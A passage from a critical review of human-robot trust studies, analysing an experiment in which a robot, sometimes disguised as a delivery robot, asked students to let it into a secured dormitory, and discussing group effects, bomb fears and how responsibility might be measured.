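The experiment involved 108 people, 47 of them alone and 61 in groups of two to five.

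| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, without the disguise | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, without the disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People were significantly more likely to let in the delivery robot than the plain one (p = 0.001). Groups also let a robot in significantly more often than individuals did (p = 0.024), mainly because they were much more willing to let in the plain one.

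Diffusion of responsibility could explain this if each member of a group felt less responsible for the building's security. But it could equally have explained the opposite result, because the robot was asking for help, and people in the seizure experiment helped less when they thought others could help. Diffusion predicts that groups will let the robot in only if their members feel less responsible for security but no less responsible for helping.

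Booth and colleagues suggest groupthink instead. Most groups did not openly discuss whether to help, and members may have suppressed their doubts or felt reassured by company. Many people also found the robot entertaining, and one student admitted letting in the delivery version only to share a video of it. Students had chosen whether to arrive alone or with friends, so the groups may already have been in a more playful mood.

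An even simpler possibility is that a group needs only one willing person to open a door. If each person had a 19% chance of helping, whatever the others did, about 39% of groups of these sizes would include someone willing to help, well below the observed 71% (ten out of 14). But the 19% is a rough estimate based on three people out of 16, and the true rate for individuals could easily be 30%. In that case, about 56% of groups would include a willing person, and the observed result would not be surprising.

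In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and they helped it in 13 of those (seven of eight individuals and six of seven groups). When nobody mentioned a bomb, people helped it in 51% of trials, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.078).

Booth and colleagues suggest that these people assumed somebody else would notice the danger and deal with it, especially in a building with security guards and staff. No participant gave this as a reason. People who were alone helped as readily as groups did, so if responsibility was diffused, it must have been shared with people who were not at the door. One student did hand the problem to somebody else by running to the security guard, who knew about the experiment and let both him and the robot in. The researchers counted the student as refusing.

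The interviews may also exaggerate how many people helped a robot they feared. According to the paper, interviewers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked those who had refused why they refused. The first question encourages people more strongly to mention a bomb they had thought very unlikely. In 18 trials people declined the interview, so any fears they had not voiced at the door went unrecorded.

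The dormitory robot had not malfunctioned, so the experiment cannot show whether being in a group makes people more willing to overlook a failure.

### Felt responsibility after a failure

None of these experiments measured how responsible people felt after a robot failed and then checked whether they complied with it. The closest ones, by Ciardo and Barlas, show that a robot's presence or instructions can reduce people's sense of control. *Social Agency as a continuum* suggests that such a reduction may underlie diffusion of responsibility, but a weaker sense of control while pressing a key or stopping a balloon is not evidence that people will follow a faulty robot guide.

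Asking the corridor volunteers afterwards would have had the same weakness as the trust questionnaire, because following the robot could itself have made them feel less responsible. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people used an automated system to help them make decisions. They relied on it much less when its threshold differed from their own, and so took on more responsibility, even though it was far better than they were at detecting what they were looking for. A volunteer who followed the robot because she thought it knew where the fire was would probably also say that it was responsible for the route. To test whether feeling less responsible makes people comply, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel before they choose an exit, for instance by telling half of them that they will have to justify their choice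 afterwards.
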